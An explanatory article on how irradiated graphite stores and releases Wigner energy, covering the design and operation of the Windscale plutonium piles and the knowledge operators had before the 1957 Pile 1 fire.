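# Wigner energy in reactor graphite and the 1957 Windscale fire

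## What were the Windscale piles, and how did they work?

The Windscale piles were two nuclear reactors on the coast of Cumberland in north-west England, on the site now called Sellafield. "Pile" was the early word for a reactor, and each of these was a stack of about 2,000 tons of graphite blocks with uranium running through it. The piles made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bombs. Pile 1 started up in October 1950 and Pile 2 in June 1951, and both ran until October 1957. Neutrons from the uranium damage the graphite, and in a cool reactor the damage stores energy. This is called Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, who discovered the effect while working on the American wartime bomb project. From time to time, the Windscale operators heated the graphite to release this energy. During one of these operations Pile 1 caught fire, in what is still Britain's worst nuclear accident.

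Most of what is known about the fire comes from a single inquiry, chaired by Sir William Penney. Penney was a leader of the British nuclear programme and was in charge of building the bombs that used Windscale's plutonium. His committee sat from 17 to 25 October 1957, starting a week after the operators found the fire, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*. It heard 37 people and reported on 26 October. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, gave Parliament only "a less technical version" (Hansard, 1957). The full text stayed secret until January 1988, and the *Journal of Radiological Protection* reprinted it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017). The committee heard witnesses while their memories were fresh, but it finished its report in ten days, and nobody closely inspected the burnt channels for another fifty years.

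### From uranium to plutonium

A reactor gets its heat from fission. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons. If one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, and the process keeps repeating, the result is a chain reaction. This is hard to sustain in natural uranium because only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting.

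New neutrons also travel too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so the reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows them down. The piles used graphite, a form of carbon, because carbon nuclei often scatter neutrons but rarely absorb them. A fast neutron loses about a seventh of its energy, on average, each time it bounces off a carbon nucleus, so it needs more than a hundred bounces to slow down fully. Some of the early bounces are hard enough to knock the carbon atom out of its place in the crystal, which is how graphite comes to store energy.

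Engineers describe a chain reaction by *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. At exactly 1 it runs at constant power, and the reactor is "critical". Above 1 the power climbs, and British operators said that the pile had "diverged". After *n* generations of neutrons the power is *k*ⁿ times what it was, so a *k* of 1.001 would multiply it by about 2.7 in a thousand generations. In a graphite reactor that takes roughly a second, which is too fast to control by hand. But a little under 1 per cent of the neutrons come out late, some of them nearly a minute after the fission, and as long as *k* stays very close to 1 the reaction cannot grow without them. This slows the climb enough for people to control it.

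The operators lowered *k* by pushing control rods into the core and raised it by pulling them out. Each pile had 24 of these rods, made of steel containing boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Twenty were for coarse adjustment and four for fine. Another sixteen rods hung above the core on electromagnets, and cutting the current dropped them in and stopped the chain reaction.

A pile needs some cooling even after it has shut down, because the fragments of split nuclei, called fission products, are radioactive and keep warming the fuel for days.

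The plutonium comes from the uranium-238. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron changes over several days into plutonium-239, which splits as readily as uranium-235 does. Because plutonium is a different element, a chemical plant can separate it from the uranium. But if the fuel stays in the reactor too long, some of the plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which bomb designers did not want. Fuel therefore had to pass through the piles fairly quickly. Operators tracked a pile's irradiation by the heat it had produced, measured in megawatt-days (MWd). One MWd is the heat produced by running at one megawatt for a day.

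### Why Britain chose graphite and air

Britain had helped the United States build the wartime bomb and expected the partnership to continue. The American McMahon Act of 1946 ended it, and Britain had to develop its own weapon, according to *Windscale* by the NDA, the public body now responsible for cleaning up the site. The military chiefs estimated that the country would need 200 bombs by 1957. A small cabinet committee gave the go-ahead in January 1947, with the aim of testing a weapon by 1952, which World Nuclear News' *UKAEA works on Windscale* calls ambitious. Construction began at Windscale in September 1947.

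Britain chose plutonium over enriched uranium-235 largely because of cost. Planners estimated that a uranium bomb would need ten times as much material for half the explosive power, and that an enrichment plant would cost ten times as much as a reactor that could supply the same number of bombs a year.

Because Britain had no enrichment plant, its only reactor fuel was natural uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction only with a moderator that absorbs very few neutrons. The candidates were heavy water and very pure graphite. Britain had no heavy water, so it used graphite.

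The Americans cooled their plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, with river water, and the British at first assumed that they would use water too. A reactor of that size needed about 30 million gallons a day, and the water had to be extremely pure or it would corrode the tubes that held the fuel. A worse problem was that water absorbs neutrons, so if the flow failed, *k* would rise just as cooling was lost. Because of this danger, the Americans kept their reactors 50 miles from any town of more than 50,000 people and 25 miles from any of more than 10,000, and built a four-lane highway for evacuation. The same rules would have excluded all of England and Wales. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) also gives the lack of land for an exclusion zone as the reason Britain turned to air. Another worry was that graphite swells under irradiation and might have blocked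 the water channels.

Engineers at Risley in Lancashire, the headquarters of the production programme, then found a way to make air cooling work by adding fins to the cans around the fuel, so that they shed heat much faster. Tests at Harwell, the government's atomic research laboratory, showed that with this and other changes, air at ordinary pressure could cool a small plutonium reactor. Christopher Hinton, who ran the production programme, estimated that doing without water would cut the cost by 40 per cent. Work on water-cooled designs stopped in April 1947. Hinton would have liked the second pile to use pressurised gas, but the cabinet committee refused and ordered two air-cooled piles.

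The designers adopted a simple cooling system. Fans blew outside air once through the core, and the hot air went up a chimney into the atmosphere. Using air avoided the sudden surge of power they feared from a loss of water, but air could feed a fire. Hot graphite reacts with air and gives off more heat, which Thermopedia, an engineering encyclopaedia, lists as the disadvantage of the design. Hot uranium metal also burns in air. Because the air was not recirculated, anything radioactive that got into it went up the chimney, where filters, a late addition, were the only barrier.

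### The core and its cartridges

The core of Pile 1 was an eight-sided stack of graphite blocks about 50 feet across and 25 feet from front to back, inside a concrete shield seven feet thick. In 1948 Walter Zinn, the director of the Argonne laboratory in the United States, told the British in which direction irradiated graphite grows. The Risley engineers redid their calculations and found that their original design would fail, so they turned the blocks on end and left gaps for them to expand into.

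Horizontal channels, 3,440 of them for fuel, ran through the graphite from the front, or charge face, to the back, or discharge face, on a square lattice with a spacing of 8¼ inches. Workers reached the fuel channels through charge holes in the front shield, each closed by a plug and giving access to four channels. *Characterisation Progress at the Windscale Pile Reactors* (Ervin, 2008) describes this four-channel arrangement, drawing on the 2007 inspections inside the burnt region.

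The fuel came in cartridges, each a rod of uranium metal about a foot long sealed in a finned aluminium can. Each channel held 21 cartridges end to end, for a total of about 72,000 in the pile. Most of the uranium was natural, but some was slightly enriched. Workers unloaded a channel by pushing new cartridges in at the front until the old ones fell out at the back into water, where they cooled before going to the chemical plant.

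Each can had to pass heat from the uranium to the cooling air while keeping the air away from the metal. A failed can was called a "burst cartridge". Air reached the uranium, which oxidised and grew hotter, and fission products leaked into the cooling air. The core held some 72,000 cans, so the designers assumed that some would burst.

The cans also absorbed neutrons, and the pile had few to spare. During construction, Harwell found that Pile 1 would need more uranium to go critical than the designers had expected. So in August and September 1950, a team under Tom Tuohy, who later led the fight against the 1957 fire, trimmed a sixteenth of an inch from a million fins. Even then, the pile at first ran about 30 per cent below its intended power.

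Narrower channels held isotope cartridges, which contained other materials for irradiation. Bismuth turned into polonium-210, which went into the device that starts a bomb's chain reaction with a burst of neutrons. The piles also made some cobalt and carbon-14 for medicine and research. Other isotope cartridges contained an alloy of lithium and magnesium, both of which burn easily. When a lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that Britain wanted for its hydrogen bomb.

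These cartridges changed as demand for tritium grew. The earliest held an alloy rod half an inch thick. The next kind held a 0.65-inch rod in an aluminium can, surrounded by a lead sleeve for weight and then a second can. After fears arose that the lead might melt, the piles used a one-inch rod in a single aluminium can, without lead, from December 1956. This cartridge held more than twice as much alloy per inch of length as its predecessor, with one can instead of two between the alloy and the air.

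### Fans and instruments

The fans stood in two blower houses, one on each side of the reactor. They forced air through the core, according to *Windscale Pile 1*, the Sellafield site's own account. There were eight main blowers, four to a house, and two boosters. The 410-foot chimney added a natural draught. Nuclear Engineering International puts the flow at two tons of air a second, carrying off 100 megawatts of heat from each pile. Other accounts rate the piles at 180 megawatts, but the lower figure may be closer to their actual output.

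Four smaller shut-down fans removed the heat left after the chain reaction stopped. The operators could also control the core's temperature by choosing which fans to run. To trigger a release of Wigner energy, they kept the air almost still so that even a few megawatts of fission would heat the graphite.

The temperature inside was measured with thermocouples, junctions of two different metals that produce a small voltage depending on how hot they are. Each one measures the temperature only at the point where it sits. J. L. Phillips, the assistant manager, asked Risley for enough thermocouples to give a complete picture of the core during Wigner releases, but Risley could supply only 66 for the graphite and 20 for the uranium. That was one for every 30 tons of graphite and one for every 172 fuel channels, so a hot spot could easily develop between them undetected.

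A separate system detected burst cartridges. Samplers in the air ducts quickly picked up a rise in radioactivity but could not identify the channel it came from. To find the channel, the operators used scanning gear at the back of the pile, with 32 nozzles that drew air from 32 channels at a time before moving to the next group. A full sweep of the core took about 57 minutes, so a cartridge that burst just after the nozzles had passed could go on oxidising for most of an hour before they sampled its channel again.

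### Why the graphite stayed cool

The large flow of outside air kept the graphite from getting very hot. In *The Description of Wigner Energy and Its Release from Windscale Pile Graphite*, a study for the eventual disposal of the core, Minshall and Wickham put the coolest parts close to the temperature of the surroundings and consider temperatures up to 250°C for the working piles. These low temperatures made the fuel cans safer but the graphite more dangerous. When graphite is hot, many of the atoms that neutrons knock loose soon return to their places, but when it is cool, more of them stay displaced and the graphite stores the energy.

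The graphite was cooler at the front of the core than at the back, because the air came in cold at the front and warmed up on its way through. In samples taken along a channel, Minshall and Wickham found that the energy released by the least heating decreased towards the hot end. This energy was therefore concentrated towards the front of the pile.

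## How does graphite store energy, and when does it release it?

Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place. A displaced atom gives off heat if it drops back into a gap in the crystal, but it must first get over an energy barrier, which rarely happens in cool graphite, so the energy stays stored. Wigner predicted in 1942 that neutrons would store energy in graphite this way. Warming the graphite lets atoms return more often, and each one that returns adds heat, so under some conditions the graphite keeps warming itself.

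The highest stored energy measured in irradiated graphite is about 2,700 joules per gram (J/g), according to *A Review of Stored Energy Release of Irradiated Graphite* (Gallego and Burchell, 2011). That is a twelfth of the heat from burning the same graphite. Irradiated metals typically store less than 1 J/g, according to *Revealing hidden defects through stored energy measurements of radiation damage* (2021).

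### How a neutron damages the crystal

Graphite consists of flat sheets of carbon atoms arranged in hexagons. Each atom bonds strongly to three neighbours in its sheet, but the sheets are only weakly bound to each other. The gap between sheets is more than twice the distance between neighbouring atoms in a sheet, which leaves room for loose atoms.

Burning one carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts (eV). The binding energy of an atom in the crystal is about 7 eV, but a collision has to deliver several times that to knock the atom clear, because the atom must force its way past its neighbours. Published estimates of this threshold range from 24 to 60 eV. The nuclear industry has mostly used 60 eV, but Gallego and Burchell consider about 30 eV more appropriate.

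A typical fast neutron leaves fission with about 2 million eV, far more than it takes to knock a carbon atom out of place. It loses a seventh of its energy, on average, in its first collision, so the carbon atom it hits recoils with nearly 300,000 eV. That atom knocks out others, which knock out more, in a process called a cascade.

Christie, Robinson and colleagues (2015), in *Simulating radiation damage cascades in graphite*, modelled such cascades atom by atom in blocks of up to 440,000 atoms. In one run they gave a single atom 1,000 eV of energy. After about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, 37 atoms were out of place. Most soon fell back, and after 1.4 trillionths of a second only 10 were still out of place.

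Under an old rule of thumb, the number of atoms displaced is the starting energy divided by twice the threshold, and about 80 per cent of the displacements leave lasting defects. With a threshold of 25 eV, an atom starting with 1,000 eV should displace 20 others and leave 16 defects. Averaged over many directions, the simulations agreed well with the rule. But they went up to only 2,500 eV, less than a hundredth of the energy of a typical first recoil, so they represent only the later, lower-energy parts of a real cascade.

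Christie and colleagues found that cascades in graphite branched and left scattered single defects. They saw none of the melting that occurs in many metals and oxides, where a cascade briefly melts a small region, which then partly recrystallises. The defects were vacancies, which are empty places in the sheets, and interstitials, which are loose atoms between the sheets. A vacancy and the interstitial that came from it make up a Frenkel pair.

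How the displaced atoms move depends on temperature. *Review of Potential Wigner Effect Impacts on the Irradiated Graphite* (Zhou, 2022) reports from several calculations that a free interstitial needs only 0.1 to 0.5 eV to move, so it can travel between the sheets even at room temperature. Many interstitials fill vacancies. Others form groups of two to four, which can grow into patches of new sheet that force the old ones apart. Under irradiation, a graphite crystal therefore expands perpendicular to its sheets, while the sheets themselves shrink as vacancies collapse. Interstitials that bond to a sheet need more than 1.2 eV to move and can stay in place for years in a cool reactor.

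### The close pair

An interstitial atom can sit right beside a vacancy, a hole of its own size, without falling in. In 2003 Ewels, Telling, Heggie and colleagues offered an explanation based on quantum-mechanical calculations. They found that an interstitial close to a vacancy can bond to the edge of the hole and to the next sheet, and that these bonds hold it in place. This close pair has 10.8 eV more energy than perfect graphite but 2.9 eV less than the same two defects far apart, so the defects tend to end up in this arrangement.

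The close pair must gain 1.3 eV to break the bonds that hold it in this state. The atom can then drop into the hole, and the crystal releases all of the stored energy as heat, eight times the energy needed to break the bonds. In experiments, graphite irradiated at low temperature gives off its first strong burst of heat at about 200 °C, and the measured energy barrier for that burst is 1.38 eV. Because this is so near 1.3 eV, Zhou treats the close pair as the main source of Wigner energy.

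If all the stored energy were in close pairs, 500 J/g would require about one atom in 170 to be out of place.

The match between 1.3 and 1.38 eV is weaker evidence than it looks. In a companion calculation, which gave 10.6 eV and 1.4 eV for the same defect, the group allowed for errors of up to 0.4 eV. At 200 °C, an error of that size would change the defect's lifetime by a factor of about 18,000. The measured barriers also depend on the assumed rate at which an atom vibrates against its barrier. T. Iwata fitted his measurements on lightly irradiated graphite with barriers of 1.34, 1.50 and 1.78 eV, using a different vibration rate for each. Minshall and Wickham used a single rate for all three and got an equally good fit with 1.47, 1.59 and 1.74 eV.

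Researchers have also proposed different defects as the source of the 200 °C burst. Earlier researchers suspected pairs of interstitials, but in 2007 Telling and Heggie argued for a single interstitial that bonds to the sheets on both sides and locks them together. Gallego and Burchell find the evidence for bonds between sheets considerable. They cite electron-microscope images in which such defects formed less often as the temperature rose towards 177–227 °C, close to the temperature of the burst. But the images show electron damage in carbon nanotubes, not neutron damage in reactor graphite, and they cannot show how much energy each defect held.

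*Defect topology and annihilation by cooperative cascading movement of atoms* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports on graphite that had spent decades in the CIRUS research reactor at Trombay in India. Neutron scattering revealed a distance between atoms that does not occur in perfect graphite. A simulation of 64 atoms, with one moved into the gap between two sheets, produced nearly the same distance. The displaced atom and the vacancy it left stored about 15 eV. At a simulated temperature of 1,000 K (727 °C), the atom returned to its sheet in two steps as its neighbours shifted to make room. At 900 K it also rejoined the sheet, but rings of five and seven atoms replaced hexagons, and about 5 eV stayed in the crystal.

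Mei, Ponciroli and Petersen (2022), in *Wigner energy in irradiated graphite*, tried to reproduce the total stored energy rather than model a single defect. They simulated the build-up of damage in two ways, by adding Frenkel pairs one after another and by letting cascades overlap. The simulated stored energy grew with dose much as it does in experiments. This supports the idea that displaced atoms hold the energy, but it does not settle which defect causes the 200 °C burst.

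### How much energy builds up

Researchers measure the total stored energy in a sample by burning it and comparing the heat with that from unirradiated graphite. The measurement is difficult because burning graphite releases about 32,600 J/g, and even a large amount of stored energy adds little to that. Most of the results date from the 1950s.

The amount of energy graphite stores depends mainly on its radiation exposure and its temperature during that exposure. Exposure is usually given in megawatt-days per adjacent ton (MWd per adjacent ton), a measure of the heat released by each ton of nearby uranium. After 5,000 MWd per adjacent ton at 30 °C, graphite holds about 630 calories per gram (2,640 J/g), enough to heat unirradiated graphite from 100 °C to 1,550 °C. After 4,500 MWd per adjacent ton at 450 °C, it holds only about 15 calories per gram (63 J/g).

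The difference arises because radiation damage in hot graphite heals during irradiation. The stored energy falls steadily as the irradiation temperature rises from 30 to 450 °C. For the same dose, graphite at 135 °C stores about half as much energy as graphite at 65 °C. The type of graphite matters little, since the energy is stored in the crystal, not in the grain or pores of the block. But the carbon does have to be crystalline, and the 200 °C burst disappears in carbon black, which has little crystalline order.

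Energy builds up quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches a limit. One reason is that neutrons also undo damage. A new cascade can break up an old cluster of interstitials and give its atoms another chance to find vacancies. At 30 °C the limit seems to be between 2,700 and 2,900 J/g.

Long exposure also changes the temperature at which the energy comes out. Gallego and Burchell give results from an American team that irradiated samples at 30 °C and then heated them in stages of three hours. In joules per gram, the results were:

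| Exposure (MWd per adjacent ton) | Total stored | Released up to 800 °C | Released from 800 to 1,300 °C | Released from 1,300 to 1,800 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 880 | 670 | 150 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 1,780 | 1,170 | 420 | 170 |
| 5,000 | 2,640 | 1,150 | 710 | 730 |

Between 2,000 and 5,000 MWd, the total stored energy rose by 860 J/g, but the amount released below 800 °C did not increase. All the added energy was stored in defects that can be removed only at higher temperatures. An operator who measured only the energy released at a few hundred degrees would have concluded that the graphite had stopped accumulating energy.

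### The release law

Defects of one kind disappear much as radioactive atoms decay. In any short period a fixed fraction of those remaining will cross the barrier, and the fraction depends on the height of the barrier and the temperature. Graphite contains many kinds of defect, so the total release is a sum over all of them:

dS/dt = −ν Σ Sᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/kT)

Here *S* is the energy still stored, and *Sᵢ* is the part held in defects whose barrier, or activation energy, is *Eᵢ*. *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. The frequency factor ν is roughly how many times a second an atom vibrates against its barrier, for which Minshall and Wickham use 7.5 × 10¹³. The exponential is the chance that a single vibration carries the atom over the barrier. The law is "first-order" because the rate of release from each kind of defect is proportional to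 the energy it still holds.

The half-life of a defect follows from this:

t½ = 0.693 / [ν exp(−E/kT)]

For a barrier of 1.4 eV at 100 °C (373 K), *kT* is 0.0321 eV and *E/kT* is 43.6. About one vibration in 8 × 10¹⁸ crosses the barrier, so at 7.5 × 10¹³ vibrations a second the half-life is about 76,000 seconds, or 21 hours. At 200 °C, *E/kT* falls to 34.3 and about one vibration in 8 × 10¹⁴ crosses the barrier. The half-life is then about 8 seconds, so the release is about ten thousand times faster than at 100 °C.

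Small differences in the barrier matter just as much, as these half-lives from Minshall and Wickham show:

| Barrier | At 25 °C | At 100 °C | At 200 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 eV | 21 days | 2.5 minutes | 0.06 seconds |
| 1.4 eV | 140 years | 21 hours | 8 seconds |
| 1.6 eV | 340,000 years | 1.2 years | 17 minutes |

Defects with barriers much below 1.2 eV cannot build up in a working pile, because they heal within about a day even in its coolest parts. The cut-off is higher in warmer parts. This is why graphite releases little energy until it is heated well above its operating temperature, typically by about 50 °C.

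The formula can also be used to check the Trombay simulation. At 1,000 K, a defect with a barrier of 1.3 eV should have a half-life of about 33 billionths of a second. The simulated pair healed about 6,000 times sooner. Its barrier must have been much lower, so it was probably not the close pair that Ewels and colleagues described.

The temperature of the burst depends partly on how fast the graphite warms. Defects with a 1.4 eV barrier release their energy fastest at 178 °C if the graphite warms by 10 °C a minute, but at 153 °C if it warms by 1 °C a minute, because slower warming gives them more time to heal at lower temperatures. Laboratories in the 1950s used different heating rates and instruments, and Gallego and Burchell warn against directly comparing the heights of the energy-release peaks those laboratories measured.

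Real pile graphite has a wide range of barriers. Minshall and Wickham modelled a sample from Pile 1 with a single barrier of 1.4 eV and 500 J/g of stored energy. The model matched the start of the release well but then predicted a sharp fall, while the sample kept giving off heat at higher temperatures. They got a better description by dividing the energy among many barriers. In one piece from Pile 2, about 300 J/g was spread between roughly 1.1 and 1.9 eV.

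They also tested whether measurements on one sample could predict the release from others cut from the same piece. They compared their predictions with earlier experiments by S. D. Preston and G. T. Melvin, who had warmed such samples slowly and held them at 120–150 °C. The release rose and fell as predicted, but the predicted heat was between 1.5 and 2.3 times what Preston and Melvin had measured. A drifting baseline in the instrument may account for part of the gap. Calculating the spread of barriers from the reactor's history is harder still, and they conclude that nobody can do it reliably for Windscale graphite, so someone has to cut samples and heat them instead.

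### When graphite heats itself

The total store does not determine whether a release will run away. What matters is how much energy comes out per degree of warming, compared with the specific heat *c*, the heat needed to warm a gram by one degree. If no heat escapes, graphite can warm itself when

−dS/dT > c

The minus sign is needed because *S*, the energy still stored, falls as the temperature rises. Once the condition holds, each degree of warming releases more than enough heat for the next, so turning off the outside heat will not stop the rise. The temperature stops rising when the easily released energy runs out, or when heat escapes as fast as the defects release it.

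Suppose that graphite at 100 °C releases 500 J/g and loses none of the heat. Its specific heat rises from about 0.9 J/g per degree at 100 °C to about 1.6 at 500 °C, with an average near 1.3. The temperature rise is then

ΔT = 500 / 1.3 ≈ 385 °C

and the graphite ends at about 485 °C.

The energy release would start slowly and then accelerate. If all 500 J/g lay behind a 1.4 eV barrier, the graphite would warm by only about 0.3 °C a minute at 100 °C, but by about 40 °C a minute at 150 °C. A wider range of barriers would make the temperature rise more gradually, and some of the energy would not be released at these temperatures. 485 °C is therefore an upper estimate of the temperature that graphite storing 500 J/g would reach.

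Scientists at Harwell observed this in samples from BEPO, the laboratory's air-cooled reactor. They warmed each sample, then cut off the heat and kept its surroundings at the sample's temperature so that it could not cool. In Zhou's account of the curves, a sample with a large store of energy began heating itself from below 120 °C, while one with a small store needed up to 160 °C. Self-heating can also vary within a single piece of graphite. Zhou describes a Russian measurement in which one spot could heat itself from 175 °C to about 500 °C, and another could not heat itself at all.

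Graphite irradiated at very low temperatures is the most dangerous. Gallego and Burchell note, for example, that warming graphite irradiated at about 30 °C to only 70 °C can make its temperature rise rapidly to about 400 °C. At 400 °C it begins to react with air. In the American tests, the most heavily irradiated samples released roughly as much energy by 800 °C as it took to heat them to that temperature. The researchers thought a release starting at 100–200 °C might heat such graphite to around 1,000 °C.

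Graphite irradiated at about 150 °C or above is much less likely to run away, because the energy it releases per degree of heating usually stays below its specific heat. It still takes less heat to warm than new graphite. If it releases 0.5 J/g per degree and its specific heat is 1.2 J/g per degree, an outside source needs to supply only 0.7 J/g per degree. A calculation that assumes new graphite would therefore underestimate how hot it would get in an accident.

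Inside a reactor, some heat escapes into the air and neighbouring blocks, but irradiation also makes graphite a much poorer conductor of heat. In one British test, irradiation at 155 °C cut the room-temperature conductivity by a factor of more than 70. Heat that defects release deep in a block therefore tends to stay there, and one part of a core can become much hotter than the parts around it.

### What an anneal leaves behind

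Heating graphite to 200–400 °C removes the defects with low barriers and leaves the others. If the same frequency factor applies, a defect with a barrier of 2 eV has a half-life of about seven months at 200 °C and nine seconds at 400 °C. With a barrier of 3 eV, the half-life would be about nine years even at 400 °C, so an anneal of a few hours would remove almost none of these defects. According to Minshall and Wickham, releasing all the energy would take temperatures above 2,000 °C, far beyond what the metal fuel cartridges in a pile could survive.

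Some damage can also remain after the graphite stops releasing heat. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutron-Irradiation Induced Magnetization and Persistent Defects at High Temperatures in Graphite*, heated the Trombay samples and found that the release began at 135 °C and was over by 380 °C. But at 465 °C neutron scattering still showed a disordered crystal. They suggest that interstitials had returned to their sheets without filling the vacancies properly, as in their simulation at 900 K. They inferred this from the average spacing of the atoms and did not observe individual defects. Their explanation fits with other researchers' finding that more heavily irradiated graphite still holds stored energy even after being heated to 1,000 °C.

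It is uncertain how violently the last of the stored energy comes out. Some measurements show a second burst between 1,200 and 1,500 °C. A French team redrew American data from 1955 and put the burst's peak at 0.9 calories per gram per degree, well above the specific heat. Gallego and Burchell got 0.67 from the same data, close to the 0.6 the Americans had reported. British researchers considered this heat insignificant, because graphite at 1,200 °C with enough air would give off far more by burning.

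The defects left after an anneal also change how the graphite behaves when it goes back into use. In new graphite, damage forms in a fairly regular crystal, and much of it has low barriers. In annealed graphite, new interstitials and vacancies form among the old defects. Minshall and Wickham, drawing on British work from 1961, explain that the disturbed crystal around these old defects lets new damage move more easily into arrangements with high barriers. The effect appears only in graphite irradiated at low temperatures, as in the Windscale piles.

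The standard release law treats each kind of defect as independent, so it leaves out defects that join up during heating and become harder to remove. Minshall and Wickham expect the error to be small for a single slow warming, such as old graphite would undergo when packed in setting cement. Over several rounds of irradiation and annealing, the error can build up. Parts of the core that did not get hot enough in one anneal also enter the next with energy left over, while neighbouring parts hold only the energy stored since. A temperature that released the energy once may not do so the next time, and at Windscale several later releases failed in parts of the core.

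## What did the operators know, and how did they release the energy before October 1957?

By October 1957 the Windscale operators had released Wigner energy from Pile 1 eight times. They knew that the graphite stored energy and that moderate heating usually released it, but they could not predict how far a release would spread through the core. They also had almost no written guidance for a release that stalled. American researchers had studied Wigner energy since the war and knew more about it, but most of their results were secret.

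### What American researchers had measured

Experiments soon followed Wigner's 1942 prediction. William Primak, a chemist at the Argonne laboratory, reviewed them in *Some Aspects of Stored Energy in Irradiated Graphite* (1955) for American readers with a security clearance. The earliest researchers bombarded graphite with neutrons from a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) in St. Louis and saw its properties change. T. J. Neubert and colleagues then held irradiated samples at 100 °C until their electrical resistance stopped changing, and found that only part of the damage had gone. Heating to 200 °C removed another part before the recovery stopped again. The graphite's stiffness also recovered, but not in step with its resistance, so the graphite evidently held more than one kind of damage.

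Researchers measured the stored energy by gradually warming an irradiated sample and comparing its behaviour with that of graphite that had no energy to release. Any extra heat had to come from the radiation damage. Maurer and Ruder found that this heat came out as the resistance recovered, but not in proportion to the recovery. Researchers therefore could not use resistance, which is quick and easy to measure, to determine the stored energy.

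Leaf and Novick made the first estimate of the energy barrier. They noticed that the temperature at which the release peaked depended on how fast they heated the sample. If all the defects have the same barrier *E*, the peak comes at the temperature *T* where

aE/(kT²) = ν exp(−E/kT)

Here *a* is the heating rate, and ν and *k* are the frequency factor and Boltzmann's constant from the release law. Peaks at two heating rates give two equations, enough to find both *E* and ν. Leaf and Novick got a barrier of 28 kilocalories per mole, or about 1.2 eV per atom, and a frequency factor of 10¹³ per second. A defect with those values has a half-life of about nine months at 25 °C and half an hour at 100 °C. This rough analysis implied that graphite could hold its energy for months in a cool reactor and lose much of it within hours at 100 °C.

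But calculations with a single barrier gave curves much narrower than the measured ones. Leaf and Novick concluded that the barriers covered a range of energies, as Neubert had already proposed for the changes in resistance and stiffness. Lees and Neubert later worked out this range for more heavily irradiated samples and found a sharp peak between 1.2 and 1.4 eV, followed by a long plateau at higher energies. The plateau was negligible after a small dose but grew relative to the peak as the dose increased.

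Minshall and Wickham found only slight signs of this shift in graphite from the piles, so it is unclear how much it affected Windscale. The repeated, incomplete anneals probably complicated the graphite's condition more than the dose alone did.

American researchers still disagreed about the release law in 1955. Some tried to keep a single barrier by changing the "order" of the process. To fit their data, Bowen and Hetrick each had to replace the first-order law with a sixth-order one, in which doubling the number of defects would make the energy release 64 times as fast. Primak considered this physically unacceptable and argued for a nearly continuous range of barriers. The dispute mattered in practice because two laws that fit the same laboratory curve can give different predictions for a reactor that takes days to warm.

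The largest body of measurements came from Hanford, where staff had monitored the graphite since the reactors began running in 1944. Two researchers there, Wheeler and O'Connor, developed a theory to predict how much energy the graphite would store, based on samples with fairly low exposures, up to a few hundred megawatt-days per ton. Primak judged that most of the older stored-energy data could give only an approximate range of barriers. He made an exception for J. C. Ballinger's results, but even these left the frequency factor uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

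American specialists recognised the danger of graphite that heats itself, which Primak called "catastrophic stored-energy release". He also cited work by Austerman in which graphite irradiated near the temperature of liquid nitrogen released energy at much lower temperatures than samples from Hanford's cooled test holes. This was worrying for a reactor that drew in outside air, although Windscale's graphite was never nearly as cold as Austerman's.

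### What reached Britain

Primak's review was marked "Confidential". *The story of the Windscale Piles* (Hampshire, 2022) recounts that the 1946 Act had ended the collaboration that might have brought such work to Britain. Even in the United States, few people saw the Hanford results, because detailed reports of most of the early studies were unavailable and the interim summaries had a limited circulation.

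The British still received some knowledge from the United States. Zinn's advice on the growth of graphite had already changed the design of the core. American scientists are also said to have warned the British that a sudden release of stored energy could start a fire. But operators could not have worked out from a general warning how much energy a particular block held or how hot it might get.

Some accounts overstate British ignorance of Wigner energy. Wigner had predicted the effect and the Americans had measured it, so Damn Interesting's *The Windscale Disaster* cannot be right, for physics as a whole, that nobody understood while the piles were being built that irradiated graphite tends to store energy. Nuclear Engineering International says more narrowly that the pile predated the annealing operation and was too poorly instrumented for it. The design supports this, because the engineers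 had allowed for the graphite to grow but had not equipped the piles to heat it. When the operators later needed to anneal the core, they had to heat it with the uranium and rely on fans and thermocouples meant mainly for normal running.

The mathematics was public. Neubert had borrowed the idea of a range of barriers from V. Vand, who published it in a British physics journal in 1943. Vand's subject was thin metal films, and Neubert was probably the first to apply the idea to radiation damage, according to Minshall and Wickham. A physicist at Harwell could have read Vand's paper, but Britain lacked the measurements on graphite.

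In the years after the fire, British researchers compared their own data with results from Hanford for graphite irradiated at about 30 °C, and the two sets agreed closely where the exposures overlapped. The Hanford data also went to higher exposures, so before the fire they could have given the British some idea of how their own graphite would change as it aged.

Laboratory measurements would not have given the operators a procedure, however. Researchers can evenly heat a sample weighing a few grams, but the Windscale operators had to anneal 2,000 tons of graphite whose history varied from place to place.

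### The surprise of 1952

In September 1952, graphite at Windscale began to release its stored energy spontaneously. EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* places the release in Pile 1, which had then been running for almost two years. Damn Interesting also describes unexpected temperature rises after two years of operation, one of them while a reactor was shut down.

Stored energy is a convincing explanation for a temperature rise during a shutdown. With the control rods in, fission has almost stopped, and the remaining heat, which comes from the decay of fission products, falls steadily. If the graphite still gets hotter while the air flow stays the same, something else must be heating it.

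The shutdown may have started the release. An hour after a reactor stops, its fission products still give off between 1 and 2 per cent of its full power. In a Windscale pile that was between one and three megawatts, about as much as the operators later used to start a release deliberately. If little air was flowing, the fission products could have warmed the cool graphite at the front enough for it to begin heating itself.

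Pile 2 had already shown an unexplained rise in temperature. It had started up in June 1951, so it had run for at most 15 months by then, and the "two years" in some accounts fits only Pile 1. The cause of the rise is less certain for Pile 2 than for Pile 1. Stored energy became an obvious possible cause once Pile 1 had heated up, but the rise alone could not prove it, because a running reactor can warm up for many other reasons, such as a blocked channel or a shift of fission from one part of the core to another.

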